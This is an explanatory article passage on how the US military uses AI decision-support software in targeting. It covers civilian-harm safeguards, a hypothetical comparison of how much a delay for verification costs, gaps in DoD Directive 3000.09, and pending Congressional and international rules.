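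The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian-harm records, according to an unreleased report described in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Officials said the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The tool could help them sort through reports, but it does not replace the authority to investigate or the lost records.

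Several of the bills in Congress would require logs or a repository of incidents. Most focus on technical failures, and few would require the military to record civilian harm or cases where people relied too heavily on a system. The Minab strike might never enter such a repository if Maven worked as designed.

### What delay can cost

Military critics object that every extra check takes time that the enemy can use. A missile launcher may fire, an enemy commander may escape, or an attack meant to protect a patrol may come too late. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that retired US Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would suit a war with a power such as China, where the pace and scale would be far greater. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm maintained that its methods could be scaled up for such a war.

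The objection is strong for some targets and weak for others. In the hypothetical cases below, a drone could check the target again in ten minutes and would catch four out of five mistaken identifications.

| | Missile launcher | Warehouse in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the enemy attacks during the delay | 30% | 2% |
| Deaths if it does | 4 | 4 |
| Expected deaths from waiting | 1.2 | 0.08 |
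| Chance that the target is misidentified | 5% | 20% |
| Civilian deaths in a mistaken strike | 3 | 5 |
| Expected deaths that the second look prevents | 0.12 | 0.8 |

On these figures, waiting causes ten times as many deaths as it prevents for the launcher, and the ratio is reversed for the warehouse. The law does not let a commander simply add up deaths on both sides, and nobody would know the percentages so exactly. But the example suggests that it would be a mistake to require the same delay for every target, or to use the launcher to justify hurried approval of strikes on warehouses.

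Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot use lack of time as an excuse for failing to verify targets if its own choice of an AI-enabled method caused the shortage. This argument is persuasive when the pressure comes from a daily target count, but it is harder to apply in a war between equals, where each side speeds up because the other has, and a side that slows down alone may lose the initiative.

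Too many warnings and forms can also make people reject good advice. An officer tired of false alarms may ignore a correct warning that a barracks is now a school, so distrust of algorithms can endanger civilians as well as protect them. Checks should therefore be strictest where the evidence is old, the surroundings are crowded and the attack can be delayed.

### The rules in late 2026

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain that it does not cover software that only analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in 2023. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until early September to update it again, but no revised text appears to be public. The law of armed conflict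 still applies to attacks planned with decision-support software. CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process AI may be used.

To close this gap, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". The retired general Bill Bender also supports oversight by Congress, but warns against constraining AI unnecessarily and expects that it will be difficult to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

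A Senate committee approved its own provisions in the summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). They would apply to AI used in targeting as well as to autonomous weapons, and would sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgement they need. On 16 September, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

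The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general but is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree to train personnel to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Human Rights Watch criticises it and similar documents for abstract talk of "responsibility" that may obscure duties states already have.

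In June 2026, governments and other organisations met in Geneva under a UN General Assembly resolution for informal exchanges on military AI, which could not impose binding rules. For that meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. A moratorium would prevent errors that come from AI, but it would also take away tools that might have found the school at Minab.

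The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December, is still a bill. The House and Senate must merge their proposals into one defence bill, and the provisions on targeting software will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that becomes law.
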